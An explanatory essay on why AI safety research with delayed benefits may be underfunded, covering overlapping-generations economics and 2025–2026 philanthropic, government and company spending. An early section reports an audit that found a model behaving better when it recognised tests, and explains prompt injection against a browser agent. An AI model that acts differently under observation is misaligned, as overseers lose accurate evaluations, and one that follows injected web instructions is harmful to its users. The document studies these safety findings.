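# Why each generation may underfund AI safety research with delayed benefits, and what sustains investment across generations

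## What delayed-benefit AI safety research is, and what counts as a generation

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation (testing what a model can and will do). Some of this work is useful within weeks, but long-horizon research brings its main benefit well after it is funded, when its funders may have left office or died. Economists have long worried that no one in particular has enough reason to pay for goods of this kind, even though everyone would like them to exist.

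The benefits of interpretability research can take a long time to arrive. In 2018 Chris Olah began trying to explain single neurons in an image-recognition network from the weights, the numbers that connect one neuron to another. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported the results of thousands of hours of this work by a team at OpenAI. Some neurons responded to curves at a particular angle, and a car-detecting neuron responded to windows above and wheels below. The team wrote that it had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model, and compared its position to that of the early microscope, which languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one.

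Interpretability research benefited safety work at another company, Anthropic, in September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an audit of the model's internals before release, the first for a frontier language model as far as the company knew. The model often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, and it never misbehaved in 100 scenarios staged to tempt it. Researchers then suppressed internal patterns that seemed to represent "this is fake" or "this is a test", and suppressing some of them led the model to misbehave in up to 8 or 9 percent of cases. Suppressing ten randomly chosen patterns produced no misbehavior. The highest rate was still below an older model's roughly 11 percent, but Anthropic had learned that its ordinary tests somewhat overstated how well the new model behaves. By June 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability to judge whether its model Mythos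 5 is aware that a reckless action is transgressive while taking it.

Progress from 2018 to that audit was indirect. The early team had found neurons that responded to several unrelated things (one fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars), and language models turned out to be full of such neurons. Researchers could separate the mixed concepts more cleanly only with a later technique, the sparse autoencoder, which the audit relied on. Amodei, who worked at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, recounts this history in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. By his account, Olah did the early work at Google and OpenAI, so a competitor of both, Anthropic, ran the first audit. In 2025, Amodei bet that a reliable "MRI for AI" would arrive within another five to ten years.

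By contrast, OpenAI had an immediate commercial reason for a safety repair it made in December 2025. The company's web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent that carries out tasks for the user, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page for the agent to follow, which is called prompt injection. Security researchers found serious flaws within days of the browser's release, and ITPro reported that analysts at the research firm Gartner had warned companies to ban AI browsers altogether. OpenAI retrained the agent's model against a new class of attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. Because Gartner was telling customers to avoid its product, OpenAI had reason to do this work even without concern for future generations.

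Much research lies between these two cases. Amodei says Anthropic intends to use interpretability commercially, in industries that will pay for explanations of decisions, so even this work has a private return. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider and several competing firms that build on its system. Competition generally pushes those firms to spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because its fees do not capture the full gain. The model covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

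### Public goods, externalities and discounting

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give the eradication of a disease as an example. Ocean fish are not a public good, because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others. Neither is an academic journal, because the publisher can exclude non-subscribers. Openly published safety findings are public goods, and so is a well-made AI benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. Regulators, customers and rival laboratories all use the scores, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that whoever wrote the questions recovers only a fraction of the benchmark's value.

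Laboratories have a reason to free ride on each other's safety research. If one laboratory is going to publish its method, another can save its money and read the paper, and if both reason this way, neither does the work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that exploratory safety research in particular may be in short supply, because the cost comes up front and the ideas spread to everyone. A public good can still be funded if one country or company has enough at stake to pay for all of it, even though others benefit too. Blomquist and colleagues, following the economist Mancur Olson, call this a "privileged group".

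An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. When a customer uses an AI image generator to make fake intimate pictures of a classmate, the harm falls on the classmate, and neither the seller nor the buyer pays for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives non-consensual images as its example and notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source".

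Long delays make the problem worse because the outsiders who would benefit may not exist yet. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture given at the University of Tasmania, points out that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. They have no market in which to pay for their own survival. An intergenerational public good is paid for by one generation and benefits everyone in later generations, whether or not they contributed.

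Discounting means counting a later benefit for less than the same benefit now. At 3 percent a year, $100 in ten years counts as about $74 today, and at 5 percent it counts as about $61. The discount factor is the weight a benefit keeps after one period's delay. At 5 percent a year, it is about 0.95 for a one-year period and about 0.3 for a 25-year period. Discounting is reasonable enough for money, which can earn interest in the meantime, but it gives strange results for lives. In the Australian Treasury lecture's example, a 5 percent rate makes Christopher Columbus count for more than all 8 billion people now alive. The arithmetic is correct, because 5 percent compounded over 500 years multiplies a value by about 39 billion.

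An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. A country that war has ruined can rebuild; after extinction there is nobody to do the rebuilding. The same lecture writes the difference into a standard formula for social welfare:

$$W = \mathbb{E}\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

Here $c_t$ is consumption at time $t$, $u$ is the wellbeing it brings, $\rho$ is the discount rate and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over possible futures. $S_t$ equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A recession lowers $c_t$ for some years, whereas extinction sets $S_t$ to 0 permanently. The size of that loss depends heavily on $\rho$. If wellbeing stays constant, wellbeing beyond the next hundred years makes up less than 1 percent of the total at a discount rate of 5 percent, and 37 percent at a rate of 1 percent.

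### Cohorts, governments and leaderships

"Generation" usually means a birth cohort, people born within the same 25 to 30 years. A wider sense matters more for funding decisions, in which a generation is a group of people who make decisions together until others replace them. A government is a generation in this sense, and lasts about four years. So is the leadership of a company or a foundation, though it has no fixed term. A board can dismiss a chief executive at short notice, and a philanthropist may keep giving for decades.

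Ten years, the longest wait for a payoff in Amodei's bet, includes two or three elections on a four-year cycle, so the officials who approved the money may all be gone when the benefit arrives. But ten years is only a third to two fifths of the span of a birth cohort. A taxpayer who was 40 at the start is 50 at the end, and most of the people who paid are still alive to benefit.

Ordinary discounting would explain little of any neglect of research with delayed benefits. At 3 percent a year, a ten-year delay reduces the value of a benefit by about a quarter, whereas an official who counts only what arrives before the next election would give it no value. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an early survey of research that might prevent human extinction caused by AI, repeats a warning that policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration.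 This observation about politics isn't backed by measurement, but it attributes the problem to the length of a term of office rather than the length of a life.

The relevant time scale depends on the research. A fifty-year program spans about two birth cohorts and a dozen governments. At the other extreme, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a period of rapid AI progress that lasts 18 months at full speed and contains all the danger in the model. Safety knowledge is a stock that lowers every later hazard, so what researchers learn early protects more of the remaining time. On that schedule, a government or chief executive who paid for research could easily still be in office when it mattered.

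### When spending is too low

Underinvestment means spending below the level at which the last dollar's benefit to everyone affected equals its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a study costs $1 million. It is worth $400,000 to the laboratory that would run it, $300,000 to other laboratories and, after discounting, $800,000 to people ten years from now. The benefits add up to $1.5 million, so the study is worth doing, and the laboratory will not do it. Further studies usually add less and less, and society should continue until the next one is worth exactly what it costs to everybody together. If $M$ is the amount of research, $B_i(M)$ its benefit to person $i$ and $C(M)$ its cost, the right amount $M^*$ satisfies

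$$\sum_i B_i'(M^*) = C'(M^*)$$

where the prime marks the extra benefit or cost of a little more research. A laboratory that looks only to its own interest stops where its own term alone equals the cost, which is earlier.

The sum depends on a moral choice about whom to count. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished the total view, which counts the worthwhile lives that extinction would prevent as a loss, from person-affecting views, which do not, because people who never exist cannot be worse off for it. Two economists could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether the world spends too little on making it safe.

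Whether safety research is underfunded depends on what the next dollar would achieve and displace, not on how small the budget looks next to spending on more capable systems. That dollar may achieve little if good researchers are scarce, and it may displace something valuable. Gan treats safety research as competing for the same chips that serve customers and train stronger models. Gan's scenario starts with 5 percent of computing power going to safety. Customers then give up services equal to 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the period, and the laboratory uses the freed computing power for safety, much of it early. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. Both numbers follow from assumptions about risk and are not forecasts, but the scenario weighs the benefit of more safety research against what is given up for it, as an argument about underinvestment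 should.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) estimate how much a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would pay to eliminate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Even using AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimate of that risk, they find that the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, and they call present underinvestment "colossal". But this is what the planner would pay for certainty of a good outcome, which no research budget can buy. Although the figure makes underinvestment plausible, establishing it would also require an estimate of how much additional research lowers the risk, which is much harder to obtain.

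### Four views and what divides them

Economists and philosophers have offered different accounts of what goes wrong, and one account on which perhaps nothing does:

- Each generation pays for benefits that only its successors receive, and so pays too little.
- Societies plan to invest and then put it off when the bill arrives, because people give extra weight to the immediate present.
- The living underinvest even in their own safety, so there would be a shortfall even if future people counted for nothing.
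- Later spending can be better than spending now, because later researchers will know more and have better tools, so a modest budget today may be the right one.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Which matters most depends partly on who would bear the harm, and when. If a catastrophe is likely within fifteen years, most of its victims are already alive and many are paying taxes, so selfishness toward the unborn explains little of the underfunding. That explanation fits much better if the danger is a century away. An early danger also weakens the case for waiting, since money saved for better research later is no use if the harm happens first.

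People may also care about their successors, though how much they do is an empirical question. A generation that doesn't care about them has no motive to fund a benefit it will never see. Even a generation that does care may procrastinate, since a voter can want safe AI in 2050 and still want this year's money spent on hospitals. Concern may also fade with distance, so that people care about their grandchildren but not about strangers three centuries from now.

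One generation may be able to bind the next with a commitment device, which is a rule, contract or fund that makes an earlier plan harder to abandon. If these devices hold, they offer a remedy for procrastination. The case for spending later also depends on them, because a society that sets money aside today for better research in twenty years is trusting about five governments in a row to leave it alone.

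## How much is spent on AI safety research, and on which kinds

Philanthropists expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. Governments spend far less. AI companies may well spend more than either, but no leading company appears to publish a safety budget, so outsiders can't calculate a reliable total for the field.

### Philanthropy

Manifund, a charitable funding website, tracks the main organizations that fund AI safety. Its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists these figures as of November 1.

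| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own projection |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate from grants in preparation in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target from a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its stated ceiling |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Its own plan |
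| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Its published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its forecast for one grant round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M | Mostly extrapolation |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, accounts for 72 percent of the total in 2025 and 54 percent in 2026. Most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

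Coefficient Giving's figures are the most reliable of the large ones. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Manifund gets a higher figure for 2025 by adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one of which is for catastrophic risks in general. Those lists also omit some grants, including a $160 million grant in 2026, Coefficient's largest ever for AI safety.

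The figures for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview are much less certain. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it has still not published a list of them. It uses "resilience" to include defenses against biological attack and AI's effects on young people. By late September the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programs, including medicine, so the estimate of $250 million for AI safety in one year may be too high. The $200 million figure for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, was a goal in a job advertisement. In August the estimate for Longview was $350 million, calculated by doubling the growth in a running total on its website over the first half of the year.

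Some money appears twice in the table. Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, which then makes its own grants. Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both distribute money from Moskovitz and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Even if every dollar from the four smaller funders (Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund) had come from another funder in the table, removing all four would lower the 2026 total by only $68 million, or less than 4 percent. Longview could cause a bigger overlap because it mostly directs other people's money.

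Timing distorts the total more. Coefficient counts a grant in the year it commits the money, and its grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, covers two years. So some of the 2026 total will pay for work in 2027 and later. Much of the total isn't for research. The same funders pay for policy work, career grants, media and events, and Macroscopic's $100 million ceiling also covers animal welfare.

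Despite these problems, giving has clearly grown very fast from a low base. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017 and about $40 million for 2019, though the 2019 figure covers only donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity to where it does most good. When *Announcing Trace* introduced Manifund's grants database, Trace, in August 2026, the database contained $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003. By November it contained $3.5 billion. The funders' forecast for 2026 alone is about half of that. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of Trace's cause labels, and that it guessed the totals of funders that don't report them. Trace's 2026 estimate for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is $25 million, while the bulletin's figure is $40 million.

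### Governments

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one of the few public budgets in the field that reach several years ahead. DSIT (2025), the government department that runs it, allotted it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, to "maintain current operations". At 2 percent inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about 6 percent less than in 2026/27. The British government thus plans to hold its spending flat or let it shrink slightly while private donors are tripling their giving.

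Only part of that budget pays for research, because AISI also tests AI systems before release and advises policymakers. AISI says its grant funding exceeds £15 million. DSIT reports that the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. Other governments have committed less. Canada has committed about $36.5 million and Australia about $20 million. In the United States, the defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering university teams awards of about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability, control and robustness.

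Some funding also combines public and private money. AISI's Alignment Project is a pooled research fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so a careless count would include the same money under three headings. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised British safety and security researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years. If that valuation uses market prices, the gift costs NVIDIA less than the stated amount.

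### Companies, and what counts as safety

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to a team working on how to align AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts publications because it lacks budget figures. A language model used titles to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers as safety research or not. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind, and falling steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. These shares are weak evidence of how much effort each lab puts into safety, because a blog post counts as much as a paper that took a year. Anthropic's share could also fall while its safety team grew, if its product teams began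 publishing more.

Budgets would not entirely solve the problem, because much of what makes a model safer also makes it sell better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and it is now an ordinary step in making a chatbot usable. The number of preprints about it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. A company could reasonably count all of its work on the method as safety spending, or none of it. OpenAI's repair of its browser agent after Gartner's warning to customers is similarly hard to classify.

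The choice greatly affects the total. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. If 2 percent of that went to safety, it would be about $195 million. At 10 percent, it would be $974 million, slightly more than half of what all the funders in the table expect to give in the whole year. Both percentages are invented, but the gap between the results shows that the uncertainty about a single company is larger than the total Britain plans to spend on AISI up to 2030.

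### Compared with spending on AI as a whole

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on computing power for research and training. That is about seven times what the listed funders gave to safety that year. Anthropic's research and development in the first half of 2026 cost five times what those funders expect to give in all of 2026. These ratios compare philanthropy with one company's research spending, which presumably includes its own safety teams, so they do not show how spending on safety compares with spending on capabilities.

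The gap is far wider for capital spending, which is mostly on data centers and the chips inside them. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) estimates from their plans that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will together spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Philanthropic giving to AI safety equals about a quarter of 1 percent of that. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, or about $2.3 billion a day, so the year's safety philanthropy would cover less than one day. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the capital total also includes things like Amazon's warehouses, and because data centers mainly serve customers, with research of any kind a small part of their purpose.

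Safety funding has not fallen behind, though. Philanthropic giving to safety is on course to more than triple, while third-quarter capital spending was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. Anthropic's computing costs have grown faster still. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

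### Conference papers

Counting papers is a way to measure safety research without relying on financial records. The three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and the middle of 2026. A language model classified each one by its title and abstract as AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety.

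| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share grew about 25-fold in seven years, a change that is hard to attribute to classification errors. The exact percentages are less reliable, because safety overlaps with related fields. A paper on why a model gave a certain answer could be classified under safety as interpretability, or separately as explainability. Some of the growth may also come from researchers describing familiar work in safety terms because the subject is now fashionable, which a classifier that uses only abstracts can't detect. The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears.

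Most of these papers have no visible link to the funders in the first table. A second search, of each paper's front page and acknowledgments, found known safety organizations, programs or funders in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available. The search misses some links, so the true number is higher. Still, universities, companies and general science budgets probably pay for most published safety research, and lists of safety funders don't include that money.

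### How much of it is long-horizon?

The same classifier divided the 2,328 safety papers into 17 subfields. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers. The next largest are alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), and safeguards (199). Adversarial robustness is about defending models against inputs designed to fool them, and red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, has 164 papers. Agent foundations, a mathematical field that studies idealized decision-makers to understand future AI systems, has 27.

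Long-horizon research makes up about 1 percent of the papers if it includes only agent foundations, 29 percent if it also includes interpretability, and 36 percent if it includes scalable oversight as well. This range is too wide to be very informative, because subfields are a poor measure of how long research takes to produce benefits. Olah's 2018 study of single neurons took seven years to contribute to an audit of a finished model. An interpretability paper from 2026 might improve the next audit within months, because Anthropic now uses such methods routinely. Work on adversarial robustness can help companies that need defenses today, but a general solution could take decades and would benefit everyone who came after.

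The figure for agent foundations is probably too low as well, because machine learning conferences favor experiments on current models and theorists often publish elsewhere. Funding may also be distributed differently from papers. By one tally, grants specifically for interpretability come to only about $1 million, while fieldbuilding has received $326 million. Funders often give general support to an organization, and its researchers then decide whether to work on next year's problem or a more distant one. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant went to Resolution, a new organization for rigorous alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, and an outsider can't tell from the grant's size when the benefits will arrive. One of Coefficient's teams plans for transformative AI within a few years, and Coefficient spreads its other AI work across earlier and later dates.

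No funder seems to record when it expects a grant to produce results, so spending on long-horizon research can't be measured directly. Spending totals also don't show whether safety research gets too little money, but grantmakers' experience gives some hints about what more money would achieve. Manifund's program grantmaking.ai had $1 million for a round in 2026, and Manifund reports that its reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications and that the money funded 33 projects. More money would probably have funded more good work there. Coefficient Giving, which has over $1 billion to commit, reports that its main constraint is staff time and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. At that scale, extra money might do little until the field has trained more researchers and grantmakers.

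## The view that each generation pays for benefits only its successors receive

A philanthropist who funds alignment research today can't charge the people it protects in 2060, who will have the research whether or not they pay. Economists study this problem with the overlapping generations model, in which people live for a few periods and each generation is young while the previous one is old.

### Samuelson's model

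Maurice Allais described such a model in 1947, and Paul Samuelson made the idea famous in 1958. The Economist (2017) explains it with an island where only the young can climb the cacao trees and the fruit soon rots. Everyone there eats well when young but goes hungry when old. The old have nothing to sell, they couldn't save fruit from their youth, and nobody will lend to them because they will die before they can repay.

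The islanders can solve this without growing more fruit. Each young person gives some to the old and expects the next generation to do the same. Food is worth more to a hungry person than to a well-fed one, so suppose the gift lowers the giver's welfare by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. Everyone then loses 1 when young and gains 3 when old. A pay-as-you-go pension works like this, since today's workers' contributions go to today's retirees instead of into savings.

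Lee (2019) explains in *Samuelson’s Contributions to Population Theory and Overlapping Generations in Economics* that Samuelson's own version had two ages of workers and one of retirees. A middle-aged worker can therefore lend to a young one and collect the debt in retirement. But the young will borrow as much as the middle-aged want to lend only if the terms are very generous. In Samuelson's example, lenders get back about 30 for every 100 they lend over a 20-year period. If each worker produces 1 per period, people consume about 1.43 when young, 0.43 in middle age and 0.13 in retirement. They would much prefer an equal split, which would give them 0.67 at every age.

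Everyone in this market trades freely but ends up worse off than necessary, even without the usual problems such as monopoly or pollution. Samuelson's remedy was a "Hobbes-Rousseau social contract", in which the young support the old and people not yet born are expected to do the same in turn.

The contract depends on there being a next generation. If the islanders knew which generation would be the last, that generation would get nothing in old age and so would give nothing when young. The generation before it would foresee this and also refuse to give, and so on back to the present. An uncertain end date weakens the contract less, because each generation still has a good chance of getting its pension.

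### Why research is harder to sustain than a pension

Rangel (2003), in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, calls a pension a backward good because it passes from later generations to earlier ones. Research benefits later generations, so it is a forward good. The direction matters a great deal when people are selfish.

Suppose each young generation can pay 1 for safety research that helps only its successors. It already has the research its predecessors funded, whether or not it pays, and research its successors fund will come too late to help it. Paying therefore costs 1 and returns nothing, so a selfish generation doesn't pay. Its successors may resent this, but unless they pay it a pension, they have nothing to withhold that it wants. According to an earlier version of Rangel's paper (2000), backward goods that yield a surplus can sustain themselves, but forward goods never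 can.

Selfish generations can still fund research if a norm links it to the pension. Under such a norm, the young pay a pension only to old people who met their own obligations when young, which included funding research. With a discount factor of 0.9, a pension worth 3 in the next period counts as 2.7 today. A young generation then has these choices:

| What it pays for | Cost now | Discounted pension | Net result |
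|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Research only | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Pension only | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Research and pension | 2 | 2.7 | +0.7 |

Each generation does best by paying for both research and the pensions of the old. The threat to refuse a pension to a generation that broke the norm is credible because the young save 1 by carrying it out and still receive their own pension, as long as they fund research. The punishment falls only on that generation.

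The pension can support only a limited amount of research. If research costs $r$, a generation complies when

$$1 + r \le 0.9 \times 3$$

so research that costs more than 1.7 cannot be sustained. More generally, if a pension costs $b$ and is worth $B$ to the person who receives it, and $\delta$ is the discount factor, the ceiling is $\delta B - b$.

This formula does not include how much the research is worth to later generations, how long its benefits take to arrive, or how uncertain they are. A project that costs 2 therefore goes unfunded even if it would be worth 100 to later generations, while a worthless project that costs 1.5 could continue forever.

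A bigger pension raises the ceiling only up to a point. If pensions costing 1, 2 and 3 are worth 3, 4.5 and 5 respectively, the ceilings are 1.7, 2.05 and 1.5. The ceiling falls at the third level because the last increase in the pension costs more than it adds. The ceiling also rises if the research benefits the generation that funds it. In the original example, a benefit worth 0.5 today raises the ceiling from 1.7 to 2.2. Research that benefits its funders within their lifetimes is therefore easier to sustain than research whose benefits take a century to arrive.

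### Could voters make the link?

Rangel also works out an electoral version in which people live for nine decades and seven age groups vote. Young workers oppose the pension because they would do better by saving. The oldest voters oppose research spending because nobody can punish them later. Research survives if voters from their forties to their seventies believe that their pensions depend on it and that the pensions are worth more than the extra tax. An older electorate can therefore help future generations. Suppose only people between 50 and 80 had enough at stake to support research. It would get three of seven votes if every age group voted at the same rate, but six of eleven if people over 50 voted at twice the rate of younger adults.

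A guaranteed pension would weaken the incentive, because a voter who can't lose a pension has no reason to pay for research to keep it. Private retirement accounts that the state could not seize would have the same effect. By contrast, a legal minimum for research spending increases the amount that can be sustained. Rangel suggests a constitutional rule requiring some spending on future generations for every dollar spent on the elderly.

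Links other than pensions are possible. Each generation also wants its successors to repay government debt and not to confiscate its savings, and later voters could make either depend on whether that generation invested in the future. A public fund that pays living citizens could give them a similar stake in its survival.

This shows that a link could work, but not that voters make one. Rangel sees little sign in public debate that voters connect social security with the environment, the example in his title. Voters in 2060 seem unlikely to cut pensions because their parents spent too little on interpretability. The link seems more plausible in a family or a workplace, where people know who did what.

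### Organizations that outlive their members

*Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) argues that members of a long-lived organization will cooperate more than their short stay would suggest. Imagine a laboratory with four members, each of whom stays for four years, with one leaving and another joining every year. A member who works for a year gives up 1 unit of benefit and produces 1.6 units, which the four share equally. Each member's share is 0.4, so nobody would work for that share alone.

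Now suppose the three newer members work and the final-year member rests. Each worker gets 1.2 but gives up 1 by working, while the resting member gets 1.2 without working. A third-year member who shirks gains 0.6 immediately. If the others then stop working for good, that member loses the 1.2 due in the final year, which is worth 1.08 at a discount factor of 0.9. Working is therefore the better choice, as it is for the two newest members. This fits Cremer's conclusion that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks.

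Cooperation in the laboratory depends on its members overlapping. If all four joined and left together, nobody would work in the final year, so there would be no reward for working in the third year, and cooperation would unravel back to the start. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proves more generally that if members live long enough and overlap for long enough, they can sustain approximately any outcome that benefits them all.

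Cremer and Kandori explain why people do work that benefits their current colleagues. Research for later members is a forward good, so it still has to be linked to something that rewards the people who do it. Rangel shows that any cooperation with a surplus can provide that link. In the invented laboratory, colleagues could require each worker to spend about 0.22 a year on research that only later members will use. If they required much more, the newest member would prefer to shirk. The easy final year serves the same purpose as the pension. A real laboratory could do something similar by promoting people partly for long-term work.

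Members must also be patient. In the pension example, each generation pays 2, half for the pension and half for research, and later receives 3. This is worthwhile only if its discount factor is at least two-thirds. At 3 percent a year, the factor is about 0.89 over a four-year term of office, which is enough. Over 25 years it is about 0.48, so the later benefit is worth only 1.43 to the generation paying, which covers the pension but not the research as well. At 5 percent the benefit is worth less than 0.9, and selfish generations wouldn't sustain even the pension. Such norms are therefore more plausible between successive leaderships than between birth cohorts.

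People also need to know what their predecessors did, often a long way back. A young person who refuses to pay a pension may be punishing a generation that broke the norm, or may just be keeping the money. To tell which, the next generation must know how the old behaved and whether the generation before them gave them a good excuse. Rangel cites a proof by Venkataraman Bhaskar that cooperation in games of this type breaks down entirely if each generation can observe only a fixed number of its predecessors, at least when nobody acts at random. A research institution might therefore need good records as much as it needs a budget.

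Even when all these conditions hold, a society can settle into paying for both pensions and research, for pensions alone, or for neither. In each case, no generation gains by being the only one to change, and the theory doesn't predict which outcome will occur. People will also fund a useless project if a norm makes their pension depend on it. The models show only that selfishness doesn't make underinvestment inevitable.

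### Caring about one's own children

Most people do care about their children, and a particular kind of care removes the conflict between generations. In Robert Barro's 1974 model, parents care about their children's wellbeing, which includes the children's concern for their own children. If $u_t$ is the wellbeing that generation $t$ gets from its own consumption and $\beta$ is the weight it puts on its children's overall wellbeing, then

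$$U_t = u_t + \beta U_{t+1} = u_t + \beta u_{t+1} + \beta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots$$

Each generation cares directly only about the next but is still linked to all later ones, so the family behaves like one person who lives forever. Rangel accepts that the problem of forward goods disappears in this case.

He doubts that people care in quite this way. Parents may want their children to have particular things, such as an education or clean air, without weighing everything the children would want for themselves. This "paternalistic" altruism works like a direct benefit to the payer, so it produces some investment. The best level of investment still requires a link to something the payer will receive later.

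Barro's families also underfund public goods, however much they love their own children. Suppose that safety research costs $1 million and, after discounting, is worth $3,000 to the descendants of each of 1,000 families. The total benefit is $3 million, three times the cost. But a family that contributes $1,000 brings its own descendants only $3 of benefit, so it does better to leave them the money directly and hope that other families pay for the research.

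Marriage between families gives many people a reason to care about the same descendant, but this helps only so much because each of them can leave the expense to the others. A person alive ten generations from now, for example, has up to 1,024 ancestors in today's generation.

This is a problem among people alive at the same time, so they can solve it with ordinary tools, without bargaining with people not yet born. A government can tax all 1,000 families, and each will be better off. AI companies could do something similar through insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that a law requiring developers to insure one another through a jointly owned insurer would in effect force them into a joint venture in safety research.

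### A risky technology passed down the generations

Restraint can also be a forward good. *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022) models generations that must decide whether to use a possibly dangerous technology, with AI as one example. Each generation lives for two periods and decides when young. Using the technology gives the young a benefit $s$. If the technology is dangerous, each use has a probability $\lambda$ of causing a catastrophe in which the young and the old each lose 1. Nobody knows whether the technology is dangerous, but everyone assigns the same probability $p$ that it is.

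Surviving a use of the technology is a good reason to worry less about it. If $p$ starts at 20 percent and $\lambda$ is one-half, one use without a catastrophe lowers $p$ to 11 percent, and a second to 6 percent. In Pitsuwan's model, this reassurance makes the present generation more careful, because if the young use the technology and survive, their successors will be bolder, and the present young will be old and exposed when that happens.

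The young are reckless because they keep the whole benefit of a risk, while the old share the harm. If the young expect their successors to take the risk anyway, they may as well take it first and get some of the benefit.

Because these incentives conflict, the model has many possible outcomes. In each, generations use the technology if $p$ is below some threshold. The table applies Pitsuwan's formulas to a benefit of 0.1 and a $\lambda$ of one-half. The best threshold is the one a planner would choose if they cared about every generation but discounted later ones.

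| Discount factor | Thresholds generations may settle on | Best threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16–27% | 14% | Always too much use |
| 0.7 | 15–31% | 19% | Too much or too little |
| 0.9 | 14–36% | 38% | Always too little use |

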